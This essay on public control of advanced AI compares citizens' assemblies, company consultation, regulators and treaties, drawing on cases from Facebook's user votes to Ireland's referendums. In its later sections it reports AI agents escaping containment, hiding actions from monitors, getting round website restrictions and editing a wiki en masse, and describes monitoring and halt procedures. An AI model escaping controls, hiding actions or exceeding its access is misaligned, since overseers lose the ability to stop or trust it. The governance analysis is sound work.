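Few of these experiments have been about AI, and companies paid for several of those that were. Two juries in Britain are an exception. In 2019 Sabine van der Veer and colleagues had 36 people in Manchester and Coventry spend five days considering whether an AI system should explain its decisions if that makes it less accurate, a question that divides specialists. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, the jurors preferred accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they thought explanations mattered at least as much.

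This result is useful because some experts had treated explanation as a requirement for all AI. The jurors' distinction between medical and hiring decisions makes sense, since a patient mostly wants to recover, while someone refused a job may want to challenge the decision. But 36 people are too few to represent a country, and without a control group, the researchers couldn't tell whether five days of discussion had changed anything.

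A more recent event, a national Deliberative Poll held by Stanford's deliberation researchers in October 2025, did have control groups. It covered the proposals in a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions on matters such as jobs, healthcare and housing. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively.

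Those numbers are enough to detect large effects but not small ones. If about half of each group supports a proposal, final answers have to differ by around nine percentage points between the national groups, or about 18 points between the Colorado groups, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The law also covers predictive systems, not generative AI, so participants were discussing something many had already met, perhaps when applying for a flat or a job.

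### Decisions that nobody can take back

Superintelligence would have effects far into the future, and the public may not be good at thinking that far ahead. Politicians may favour quick results because they face elections, but surveys in Finland found that ordinary citizens were more short-sighted than senior officials. If the same is true elsewhere, consulting more people could make long-term decisions worse.

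Rose, Newig and Jager (2025), in *Does participatory governance help address long-term environmental problems?*, tested this on 303 of the German group's cases. They counted a problem as long-term if people could not solve or reverse it within a reasonable time. Filling and sealing a nuclear waste store is an example, because a later leak may be impossible to repair. For long-term problems, intensive deliberation was associated with stronger environmental protection, but whether environmental and business interests were represented made no difference. For short-term problems, representation made a difference and intensive deliberation did not.

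This is probably the best evidence for a citizens' assembly on superintelligence, rather than a mass survey or a negotiation between interest groups. It is still only a correlation, and it comes from decisions about hazards that scientists understood fairly well. People deciding where to bury nuclear waste can learn how radioactive it is and how long it will stay that way. Nobody can give an assembly equally reliable figures for the chance that a superintelligence would escape control, and a well-run discussion can't make up for their absence. The assembly could still decide how certain it wants to be before anyone goes ahead.

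No review can include a decision like this one, because nobody has ever made one. But researchers could get much better evidence about smaller decisions on AI. A company that had to settle 60 disputed questions about its model rules could pick 30 at random, send them to a citizens' panel and adopt the answers, and let its staff settle the rest. A year later, independent judges who didn't know who had decided each rule could compare how well the rules had worked. The random choice would remove the problem in the table of 200 authorities, and the company would learn whether public input had improved its rules or only made them more popular.

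## Whether those in power act on public input

Uptake is the extent to which decision-makers carry out what a public process recommended. It is separate from the quality of the recommendation, because a government can fully carry out a foolish one. A citizens' assembly might also reach an excellent decision about superintelligence, but it would make no difference if companies and governments ignored it.

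In *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (2022), Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, including Landemore, looked back on nearly 200 citizens' assemblies and similar bodies. They concluded that most had changed little because politicians picked out the recommendations they liked. The exceptions can help explain what makes an authority act.

### Facebook's user votes

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of service, and a consumer website warned that the company could keep people's photos after they closed their accounts. Users protested, and Facebook restored its old terms. It then wrote two new governing documents and put them to a user vote, which would bind the company if 30% of active users took part. Later proposed changes would also go to a vote if they drew more than 7,000 substantive comments, according to DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012).

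| Vote | People who voted | Votes needed to bind Facebook | What voters preferred | What Facebook adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 (0.3%) | 60 million | New rules (74%) | New rules |
| June 2012 | 342,632 (0.04%) | 270 million | Old rules (87%) | New rules |
| December 2012 | 668,872 (0.07%) | 300 million | Old rules (88%) | New rules |

After the first vote, in which users sided with the company, ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009) reported that Facebook would honour the result even though turnout had missed the required threshold, and would consider lowering the threshold. Facebook never lowered it. The Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* and Schrage (2012), in *Our Site Governance Vote*, recorded that the company invoked the threshold twice in 2012 to overrule voters who disagreed with it.

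One change proposed in the December vote was to end user voting. Elliot Schrage, a Facebook vice president, argued in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (2012) that the 7,000-comment trigger had rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. Facebook could also reasonably object to obeying 0.07% of its users, since people who vote on a privacy policy are probably unusual. But the other users' silence wasn't evidence that they agreed with the company. Facebook could have learned much more about what its users wanted by surveying a random sample of 1,000 of them, at little cost.

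Facebook's rules looked like L4 on the Democracy Levels, because a fixed condition triggered a vote that could bind the company, but in practice they never got beyond L1. The comments may have had more influence than the votes. Schrage wrote in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* that Facebook had made dozens of substantive changes in response to more than 150,000 comments.

### Britain's debate on modified crops

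In 2003 the British government paid for a national debate called "GM Nation?" before deciding whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. An advisory commission had suggested the debate, and an independent board ran it. The government promised to take the findings into account and publish a response. People held meetings around the country, and by 11 July they had returned over 17,000 questionnaires, according to Hansard (2003), the official record of Parliament.

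FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) reported that all seven of the board's main findings showed the public was unconvinced by GM. The public showed little support for growing the crops soon. People already involved in the issue were the most hostile. Others were more open-minded, but seemed to become more hostile as they learned more.

The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced the government's decision in March 2004. She opposed growing GM beet and oilseed rape but agreed in principle, with conditions, to one kind of GM maize. Two of the three outcomes matched the opposition voiced in the public debate, but she based her decisions on trials of how the crops affected farmland wildlife (Hansard, 2004). An opposition MP, John Whittingdale, said that 90% of the public had opposed commercial growing in the debate, and asked what the point of the exercise had been. Beckett replied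 that the commission had never intended a referendum, only a way of exploring people's concerns. She also argued that the planned rules on labelling and on separating GM crops from others gave people the strong regulation they wanted.

Three weeks later Bayer, the only company with permission to grow GM maize in Britain, gave up its plans, saying the government's constraints had made the crop uneconomic (Times Higher Education, *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK*, 2004). Most participants therefore got the outcome they wanted, although the government had decided against them. Measuring uptake requires finding out why an outcome occurred as well as whether it did.

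### Why counts of the French convention's success differ

President Emmanuel Macron promised much more than Beckett had. In 2019, after the Yellow Vest protests over a planned rise in carbon tax, he announced a climate convention of 150 people, chosen by lot, to find fair ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. Macron said their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or straight into regulations. Lawyers helped the members write proposals that could become law. The convention took nine months, cost €6.7 million and produced 149 proposals.

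Macron immediately rejected three proposals: a 4% tax on company dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways, and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Ministers reworked many of the others before sending a bill to parliament, which passed a law in July 2021. Macron had also offered a referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution, but he could not get enough support in parliament to hold it.

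Estimates of how much the government carried out differ enormously:

| Who counted | When | Carried out | Modified or under way | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French government | Early 2021 | 50% (75 proposals) | 48% (71) | 2% (3) |
| Courant | June 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

The government's figures, which come from Natura Sciences (2021), include about 40 measures in a bill that the National Assembly had not yet debated. In *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*, Courant (2021) counted what was in the bill and in direct government orders. In *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) could include four more years of policy.

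The score depends even more on how weakened proposals are counted than on the date. The convention scores 71% in the 2025 study if a weakened proposal counts as a success, about 46% if it counts as half a success, and 20% if it counts as a failure. The corresponding scores from Courant's figures are 47%, 29% and 10%.

It is often unclear whether a weakened proposal should count as a partial success or a refusal. Members of the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat asked for a ban on advertising the most polluting products. The bill instead relied on industry codes of conduct, and the convention noted in its own review (Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat, 2021) that these had no specified content, penalties or deadlines. Members also wanted €200 million a year for cycling, but Réseau Action Climat (2020), a network of environmental groups, found that the government had budgeted less. The cycling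 money can reasonably be called a partial success, but replacing a ban with voluntary codes is closer to a refusal.

All these counts also weight minor and major measures equally. The measures could instead be judged by how much of the convention's target they would achieve. The government estimated between half and two thirds, but the High Council on Climate, an official advisory body, thought the true figure was probably lower.

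When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. About 20 of them gave zero on many questions regardless of how much the government had done, so the average partly reflects a protest. But their work had some influence. Averchenkova and colleagues found that several proposals had not been part of the political debate before the convention. They also found that the government was more responsive to detailed proposals and preferred incentives to regulation. The preference for incentives is a bad sign for an assembly on superintelligence, whose most important recommendations would probably be restrictions on powerful companies.

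### Ireland's assemblies and referendums

Ireland's constitution can change only by referendum, so a referendum is the obvious next step when an Irish assembly proposes an amendment. The Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014 consisted mainly of 66 randomly selected citizens and 33 politicians. The government then committed to three referendums, on same-sex marriage, the minimum age for presidential candidates and the voting age, but held only the first two, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation. In May 2015, 62% of voters approved same-sex marriage (Carnegie UK, *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland*, 2026). On the same day, voters rejected a lower minimum age for presidential candidates by almost three to one.

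A second assembly, with 99 citizens and no politicians, considered abortion from 2016. Both houses of parliament approved its creation in a resolution that also required the government to answer each recommendation. According to the Council of Europe's *Public debate concerning abortion and the repeal of the eighth amendment*, the assembly heard legal and medical experts over five weekends and recommended changing the constitution. In December 2017, a parliamentary committee that had studied its report called for a referendum. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

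These two results made Ireland the standard example of a country that acts on its assemblies' recommendations. politicalreform.ie's *What happens after a citizens assembly* (2018) raised the question of what had happened to all the other recommendations, along with the common criticism that governments pick the convenient ones to act on. One example is the voting-age referendum, which never took place. A government can quietly drop a proposal until it has called a referendum on it.

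Voters can also reject proposals that grow out of an assembly's work. In March 2024, Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that had come from a later assembly. The government had changed the assembly's wording, so it is unclear whether voters rejected the assembly's ideas or the government's version of them. Still, a refusal by voters is very different from a refusal by a minister, because voters have to live with the decision they make.

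### Taiwan on Uber and fraudulent advertising

Taiwan's government has acted on public input without a referendum. In 2014 a minister, Jaclyn Tsai, asked a group of volunteer programmers to build a way for the public to discuss new laws. The following year they used Polis to ask drivers, passengers and others how to regulate Uber. Participants agreed on points such as proper insurance, which the government raised in talks with Uber and the taxi industry. In 2016 it adopted rules for taxis booked by app. Uber still resisted, suspending its service in February 2017 after the government raised fines and returning two months later in partnership with licensed car-hire companies. Public agreement gave officials a position to defend, but they needed fines to make Uber accept it.

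The 2024 assembly on fraudulent advertising led to action even sooner. It met in March, and the legislature passed an anti-fraud act on 12 July. The act bars large advertising platforms from carrying fraudulent content. If they learn that an advertisement is fraudulent, they must take it down and tell the police who paid for it, according to Taipei Times' *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*. By September, the digital ministry had designated four foreign platforms that had to comply, as Baker McKenzie's *New anti-fraud regulations for online advertising platforms* reports.

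The assembly can take credit for only part of the act. Much of it concerns other matters, such as prison sentences of up to ten years for large frauds, which Focus Taiwan's *Anti-fraud act clears legislative floor* (2024) listed first. The government also wanted to reduce fraud anyway. The assembly probably helped most with the rules for platforms, where ministers could expect resistance from rich foreign companies and accusations of censorship. The ministry that organised the assembly was responsible for enforcing those rules, which also helped.

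### Processes about AI itself

It is harder to find a government that has changed an AI rule because of a citizens' panel. While Belgium held the EU's rotating presidency in the first half of 2024, it had 60 randomly selected people discuss AI over three weekends. Their report was meant to inform the EU's priorities for the next five years. But negotiators had agreed the main terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, before the panel met, so the panel could influence only later policy. It is difficult to connect any particular European rule to its report.

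Britain's People's Panel on AI met around the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Connected by Data's *Data and AI Public Engagement Community of Practice* (2026) describes the panel as a proof of concept. It also covers a public deliberation about Magic Notes, a program that transcribes and writes up casework. There, 74% of participants thought the benefits outweighed the risks, although they worried about mistakes and about staff relying on the program too much. The company behind Magic Notes helped run the deliberation, and a favourable verdict on its existing product did not require it to give anything up.

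The Citizens' Track casebook contains more than 80 examples of public participation in AI. Connected by Data is considering a common format for describing such processes and their outputs. If the format also included what each authority promised and what it did a year later, researchers could compare how far authorities acted on public input across dozens of cases. The clearest results so far come from AI companies. Anthropic added a disability principle to its constitution, and OpenAI adopted a change to political content but refused a bolder one.

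### Team Mirai

A political party can act on public input without having to persuade a government to listen first. The engineer and novelist Takahiro Anno founded Team Mirai in Japan in 2025, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A citizen describes a problem to the party's chatbot, which asks follow-up questions.
2. The AI drafts a policy proposal. The party receives the AI's summary only if the citizen confirms that it matches their experience.
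3. If enough other citizens support the idea, it becomes an official proposal, which the party's lawmakers may introduce in parliament.

The party won a seat in the upper house in July 2025. In February 2026 it won almost 7% of the vote and 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house. Its members have good reason to act on public input, because supporters who see nothing happen can vote for someone else. But the party needs other parties' votes to pass anything, and many of its bills are small and uncontroversial, such as one to offer men the vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes cancer.

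The party Team Mirai takes no position on divisive issues. It puts them to a direct vote and does not act without consensus. This approach would probably leave AI companies to decide whether to build superintelligence. In July 2026, about 50 researchers and practitioners discussed the party and similar projects at a workshop in Seoul, then voted on statements using Polis. The statement with the widest agreement was that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail under real political incentives.

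### Is it participation-washing?

Critics use "participation-washing" to describe a consultation that makes an organisation look accountable while it keeps full control of the decision. The complaint predates the current AI companies. In 2009 researchers called Facebook's first vote "democracy theatre" and said it used "the appearance of democracy and user involvement to ward off future criticism," according to IT Pro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*.

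Motives are hard to prove, so it is easier to ask whether any realistic public response could have changed the decision. Facebook's 2012 votes fail this test badly, because hundreds of millions of people would have had to vote to stop the company. Facebook had earlier offered to consider a lower threshold, which makes the failure harder to excuse.

"GM Nation?" is a less clear case. A minister said beforehand that the government would judge the debate by the opportunities it gave people to understand the issues and reach their own view (Hansard, 2003). By that standard, the debate could succeed without affecting the decision. The government was fairly open about this, but it had also promised to take the findings into account, which many participants would naturally have understood as a promise of some influence.

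The accusation does not fit the French convention well, because most of its proposals led to at least some policy. Macron's fault was to promise what he could not deliver, since a president cannot make parliament pass a bill unchanged. Courant feared that such disappointments could damage the reputation of deliberative politics. They apparently did not damage it among the convention's members, who gave the government 3.3 out of 10 but, at the same meeting, gave citizens' assemblies 7.7 for their ability to improve French democracy.

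The Irish referendums easily pass the test, because the public could say no and did. For AI companies, the test suggests that before a consultation starts, the company should name an answer it would not like but would carry out.

### What went with uptake

A commitment made in advance seems to help only if it specifies what happens next and sets achievable conditions. Courant thinks France should have promised from the start to hold a referendum on the convention's whole report, as Canadian provinces did for their assemblies. British Columbia made such a promise but kept its old voting system in 2005, because about 58% of voters supported the new system its assembly had recommended and the government had set the threshold at 60%.

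A duty to reply in public is weaker than a duty to accept recommendations, but it forces an authority to defend any refusal publicly. In France, members of the citizens' assembly met to grade the government's reply, and their low grades made national news. Giraudet and colleagues want future assemblies to know before they begin how the authorities will follow up on their proposals.

Someone in power also has to be responsible for the next step. In Ireland this was a parliamentary committee, and in Taiwan it was a ministry that could write regulations. Belgium's panel reported to EU institutions in general, which made it easy for each to leave the matter to the others.

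These cases are few, and the conditions may reflect an authority's willingness to act more than they cause it. A government that already wants to legalise same-sex marriage, for example, will readily promise a referendum on it. None of these authorities had to give up anything as valuable as the lead in a race to superintelligence. The Taiwanese cases are the closest, because the companies had a lot to lose, and in both cases the government used the law to make them comply.

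## The designs compared on an urgent decision and a slow one

Ireland held a referendum on abortion 22 months after setting up its assembly on the issue. Taiwan took about four months to turn its assembly's work on fraudulent advertising into law. Some decisions about superintelligence could take that long, but others might have to be made within a month. This section compares the designs on two invented cases, one urgent and one slow.

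In the urgent case, researchers at an AI company find that an unreleased model is rapidly speeding up work on its successor, and nobody outside the company knows. The successor's main training run is due to start in two weeks, and someone has to decide before then whether to stop. Some researchers want to stop because they don't understand the model well enough to trust what it is helping to build. Others think a rival is probably at the same stage.

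In the slow case, the world has two years to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence. Everyone knows about the choice, and no company can build superintelligence before the two years are up. If the world hasn't decided by then, the companies will build it.

### How close the urgent case is to reality

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it when its models improve at twice the best rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause of the speedup. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told investors in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

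METR had staff inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 to measure the effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

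Cotra argues that the researchers must have sped up far more than that. Progress depends on computing power as well as ideas, so doubling its pace through ideas alone requires ideas to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding ideas takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that the present figure is about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12.

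It is less clear whether the acceleration will compound. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon do all the work of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow it. If the acceleration does compound, Cotra's simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The slow case's two years would then be available only if someone slowed development first.

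### How long decisions have taken

The length of task that AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR. They measure a task by the time a skilled person needs for it, and look for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. At that rate, AI would change a great deal during most public processes:

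| Process | Time taken | Task length would multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in training, 2026 | 11 days | 1.07 |
| US bank rescue, from the Treasury's request to the president's signature, 2008 | 13 days | 1.09 |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, 2026 | 11 weeks | 1.6 |
| Taiwan's assembly on fraudulent advertising, to the vote on the act, 2024 | 4 months | 2.2 |
| France's climate convention, 2019–20 | 9 months | 5.7 |
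| California's SB 53, from introduction to taking effect, 2025–26 | 12 months | 10 |
| Ireland's assembly on abortion, to the referendum, 2016–18 | 22 months | 70 |
| Montreal Protocol, from the start of talks to taking effect, 1986–89 | 25 months | 120 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force, 2021–24 | 39 months | 1,800 |

Nobody knows whether the trend will last three years, and a model that can do tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as dangerous. But members of an assembly that ran as long as France's could hear evidence about one generation of models and vote when a much more capable one was in use. They would need a new briefing before the vote, or a question whose answer did not depend on what current models could do.

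ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The task lengths were less certain. A systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the present pace. An error of that size matters little to a decision that takes two years, but it could easily mislead a company judging whether its newest model has passed a threshold.

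### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September, a research model at OpenAI found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot while working on a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, so the model kept running until someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later.

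On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press). Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't disclose this until 23 October (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*), so the models had been training again for three weeks before the public could object.

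OpenAI made both decisions itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, which the company has been rewriting since August, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Outsiders had some influence on the decisions but no vote. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

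According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company has since built a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of people or software deciding to intervene. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), internal teams have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If they can't rule one out in that time, they are expected to pause the activity.

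Stopping therefore takes seconds or minutes, but OpenAI took 11 days to decide whether to restart. No assembly could have met and deliberated in that time, but a regulator, a court or a standing panel could have reviewed the evidence. Public control may be easier to arrange over the restart than over the stop, since an unnecessary stop can usually end the next day.

Specialists at different companies also came to different conclusions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its earlier pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. Both companies may have been right about their own models, but each judged itself by its own standard.

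### The comparison

Each row of the table takes a design as its supporters describe it and assumes that someone has already set it up.

| Design | Who would know about the model in the urgent case | Who decides | Time for the urgent case | Time for the slow case | Who can enforce the decision | Who can remove the decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Nobody, unless the company or an evaluator tells the members | Members chosen by lot | Months, which is too late unless they set limits beforehand | About nine months | Governments, if they adopt the result | Nobody, though members soon step down |
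| Company that consults the public | The company | The company, after asking users | Days for a survey, if it is willing to reveal the model | Months | The company, over itself only | Its board |
| Elected government | Officials, if the law makes companies report it | Legislators, or a regulator or president with existing powers | Hours or days with existing powers; about two weeks for an emergency law | One to three years | Regulators and courts, within one country | Voters, at the next election |
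| International body | Inspectors, if a treaty admits them | Member governments | Weeks or more, unless inspectors can order a halt | About two years for a quick treaty | Member governments | Voters, in countries with free elections |
| Wide ownership | Directors | Directors, or shareholders in a vote | A day for directors; at least ten days for shareholders | One or two annual meetings | Directors, over one company | Whoever holds most of the votes |
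| Wide access | Nobody outside the company before release | Each user separately | No joint decision | No joint decision | Nobody | Nobody |
| Expert panel | The panel, if it already works inside the company | The experts | Days if already inside; about 11 weeks if not | Months | A government that gives the panel power | Whoever appoints it |
| Secret national project | Its managers and the president | The president | Minutes or hours | As long as the president likes | The state, within one country | Voters, if they find out |
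| Company alone | Its managers and researchers | The chief executive and the board | Seconds to halt a job; days to settle what happens next | Any time, but for itself only | The company, over itself only | The board, or the body that appoints the board |
| The AI itself | The AI | The AI | Seconds | Seconds | The AI, if people have given it enough control | Nobody, unless it accepts shutdown |

The column on who would know matters most in the urgent case, because nobody can make a decision about a model they don't know exists. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which is one day longer than the case lasts, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But a model that sped up research without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer would probably not count as an incident. Large companies must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they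 use internally, but normally only every three months.

An elected government can act quickly in an emergency. On 20 September 2008, the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to rescue the banks. The House of Representatives rejected the first bill on 29 September, and President George W. Bush signed a revised one on 3 October. But the bank failures were public, and Congress would not face the same pressure to act on a secret model. A regulator that already had the power to suspend training would be quicker, and could act without revealing to the public what the model can do.

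A company deciding alone is the fastest human decision-maker in the urgent case but one of the weakest in the slow one. It can stop its own model in seconds but not a rival's, and its managers have a strong financial reason to decide that the model is safe. A citizens' assembly is better suited to the slow case, which it could study for nine months with no shares at stake. It would probably not hear about the urgent case in time.

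International bodies do badly in the urgent case, and in the slow one a treaty could come just too late. The Montreal Protocol took about nine months to negotiate and another 15 to take effect. Treaties can move faster when few governments have to agree. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the text of a partial nuclear test ban in under two weeks, although earlier talks had lasted years, and the ban took effect that October. An agreement on superintelligence could start with the United States and China alone. In September 2026 their presidents agreed to share information on AI dangers, as Condon reported, but Trump said afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes."

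The last column is less reassuring when a decision cannot be reversed. Voters could punish a president who let the training run go ahead, but they might have to wait up to four years. Shareholders could replace the directors sooner if they had the votes, but at Anthropic they do not.

### Too slow, too little expertise and no access to secrets

Opponents of public control usually complain that the public takes too long to decide, that it doesn't understand the technology, and that nobody can safely tell it the secrets it would need.

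The complaint about speed holds only in the urgent case, where it also applies to outside experts. METR needed 11 weeks, about 15 interviews and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. In the urgent case, evaluators who arrived after the alarm would not finish their review before the training run began. They would have to be inside the company already and know its data well.

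Measuring the acceleration requires expertise, but expertise doesn't settle what to do about the result. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated that one of the indicators in that version implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

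Suppose a law told companies to stop when AI had doubled the pace of their progress. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the law used the central estimate, Anthropic could continue. If it required companies to stop unless they could rule out a doubling, Anthropic would have to stop. More expertise might narrow the interval, but it can't show which rule is right, because that depends on how much risk people will accept for faster progress. A citizens' assembly is well suited to that question and could answer it months before any emergency.

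METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This reason is convenient for Anthropic but also reasonable, since publishing a faster way to build AI would make the race worse. People can choose a safety limit in advance without such details, but those who later judge whether a company kept to the limit need them, or at least need advisers who have seen them.

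### Dividing the work

The main reply to the three complaints is to give citizens only the parts of the job they can do well. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 essay, separates four tasks. An assembly should say what society values and how much risk it will bear. Specialists should diagnose a technical incident, because the work is fast and highly specific and may involve dangerous information. Officials should choose the emergency response, within limits an assembly helped set beforehand. Afterwards, an assembly should review whether the institutions acted legitimately.

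Applied to the urgent case, the arrangement might work like this:

1. A year earlier, an assembly decides that no company may start a major training run unless it can rule out that AI has doubled the pace of its research. The legislature makes this law.
2. Evaluators inside the company see the new measurements and tell the regulator within a day.
3. The regulator suspends the training run, and a court has ten days to confirm or cancel the order.
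4. Six months later, a new panel of citizens examines the evidence, in private where necessary, and publishes a verdict on the company, the evaluators and the regulator.

Citizens spend months on the first and last steps, and nobody waits for them during the emergency. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* suggests a natural place to apply the limit. It argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that rewards models for completing tasks. An assembly could decide what those documents must prove and how strong the proof must be.

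### Juries, central banks and intelligence services

Courts have divided work between experts and ordinary people for centuries. Specialists testify, a judge rules on the law, and jurors who may know nothing about DNA or accounting decide whether the prosecution has proved its case. Jurors can also keep secrets. In 2015 a London jury acquitted Erol Incedal of preparing acts of terrorism after hearing much of the evidence in closed court, and its members may not reveal what they heard.

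American grand juries are an even closer model for a standing review panel. Between 16 and 23 citizens meet in secret, often for as long as 18 months, and decide whether the evidence justifies a criminal charge. The jurors can call for documents and witnesses, but prosecutors choose most of what they see, and jurors rarely refuse to charge anyone. A citizens' panel reviewing an AI company would have the same problem if it relied on the company or the regulator to select its evidence, so it would need its own lawyers and technical staff.

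Central banks show how a public goal can guide rapid decisions by specialists. The British government sets an inflation target of 2%, and a committee of nine at the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. When the pandemic struck in March 2020, the committee cut rates twice in just over a week without waiting for its scheduled meeting. If inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point, the bank's governor has to explain why in a public letter to the chancellor.

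That system depends on inflation figures the bank doesn't control, which a separate statistics office publishes every month. But the company owns nearly all the data on the pace of AI research and can argue about what they mean, so independent measurement would matter as much as the limit itself.

Oversight of intelligence services deals with secrecy more directly, but its record is mixed. Small committees of the US Congress can learn things that the public cannot. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans, and Clapper said no. Wyden knew this was untrue, but secrecy rules prevented him from correcting it in public. Americans found out three months later because Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked classified documents.

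METR's position at Anthropic was somewhat better than Wyden's. It could not publish the evidence Anthropic removed, but it had the right to say that some had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. A good law would also let evaluators take everything to a regulator or a vetted citizens' panel, including what the company wanted to keep from the public. In September, Amodei pledged to give evaluators the right to publish findings without Anthropic's editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*), but that right is worth much less if the company can still remove the evidence behind the findings.

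### Where the division of work fails

The arrangement fails completely if nobody outside learns of the event. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got round the restrictions on an Australian government website with Medicare statistics, and TechSpot reports that the authorities heard about it only in September. Nolan mentions that OpenAI's agents had earlier taken over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI did not disclose this until researchers found out. Outsiders could eventually notice these incidents because the agents acted on other people's computers, but a model that speeds up research inside the company leaves no such trace.

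Existing rules do little to fill this gap. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law, but the framework's risk procedures cover released models and, only in some cases, internal ones. Outside evaluators may help more. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that the company began in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Employees can also speak out, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". A general warning like that draws attention, but a regulator would need measurements from a particular model before it could suspend a training run.

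Limits set in advance can also miss the event that happens. An assembly that met after the attack by OpenAI's agents in July might have concentrated on hacking and internet access, and written nothing about a well-behaved model that was making research ten times faster. The members could add a general rule, such as an automatic stop whenever evaluators and the company disagree about a serious risk, but a rule that broad would give unelected evaluators a great deal of power.

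Even a precise limit leaves power with whoever does the measuring, because a small choice of method can decide whether the company has to stop. Although citizens can say in advance who gets the benefit of the doubt, the measurements will still be uncertain.

Reviewing a decision afterwards cannot fix a permanent mistake. If a training run produced an uncontrollable superintelligence, a panel that met six months later could do nothing about it. Citizens or their representatives therefore need to give permission before anyone takes a step that nobody can undo.

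### Which designs can be combined

In the urgent case, a stop would work best if it combined company controls, embedded evaluators, a regulator and limits set by citizens, all of which have to work together. If reporting, diagnosis, the order to stop and the company's obedience each succeed independently nine times in ten, all four succeed only about 66% of the time.

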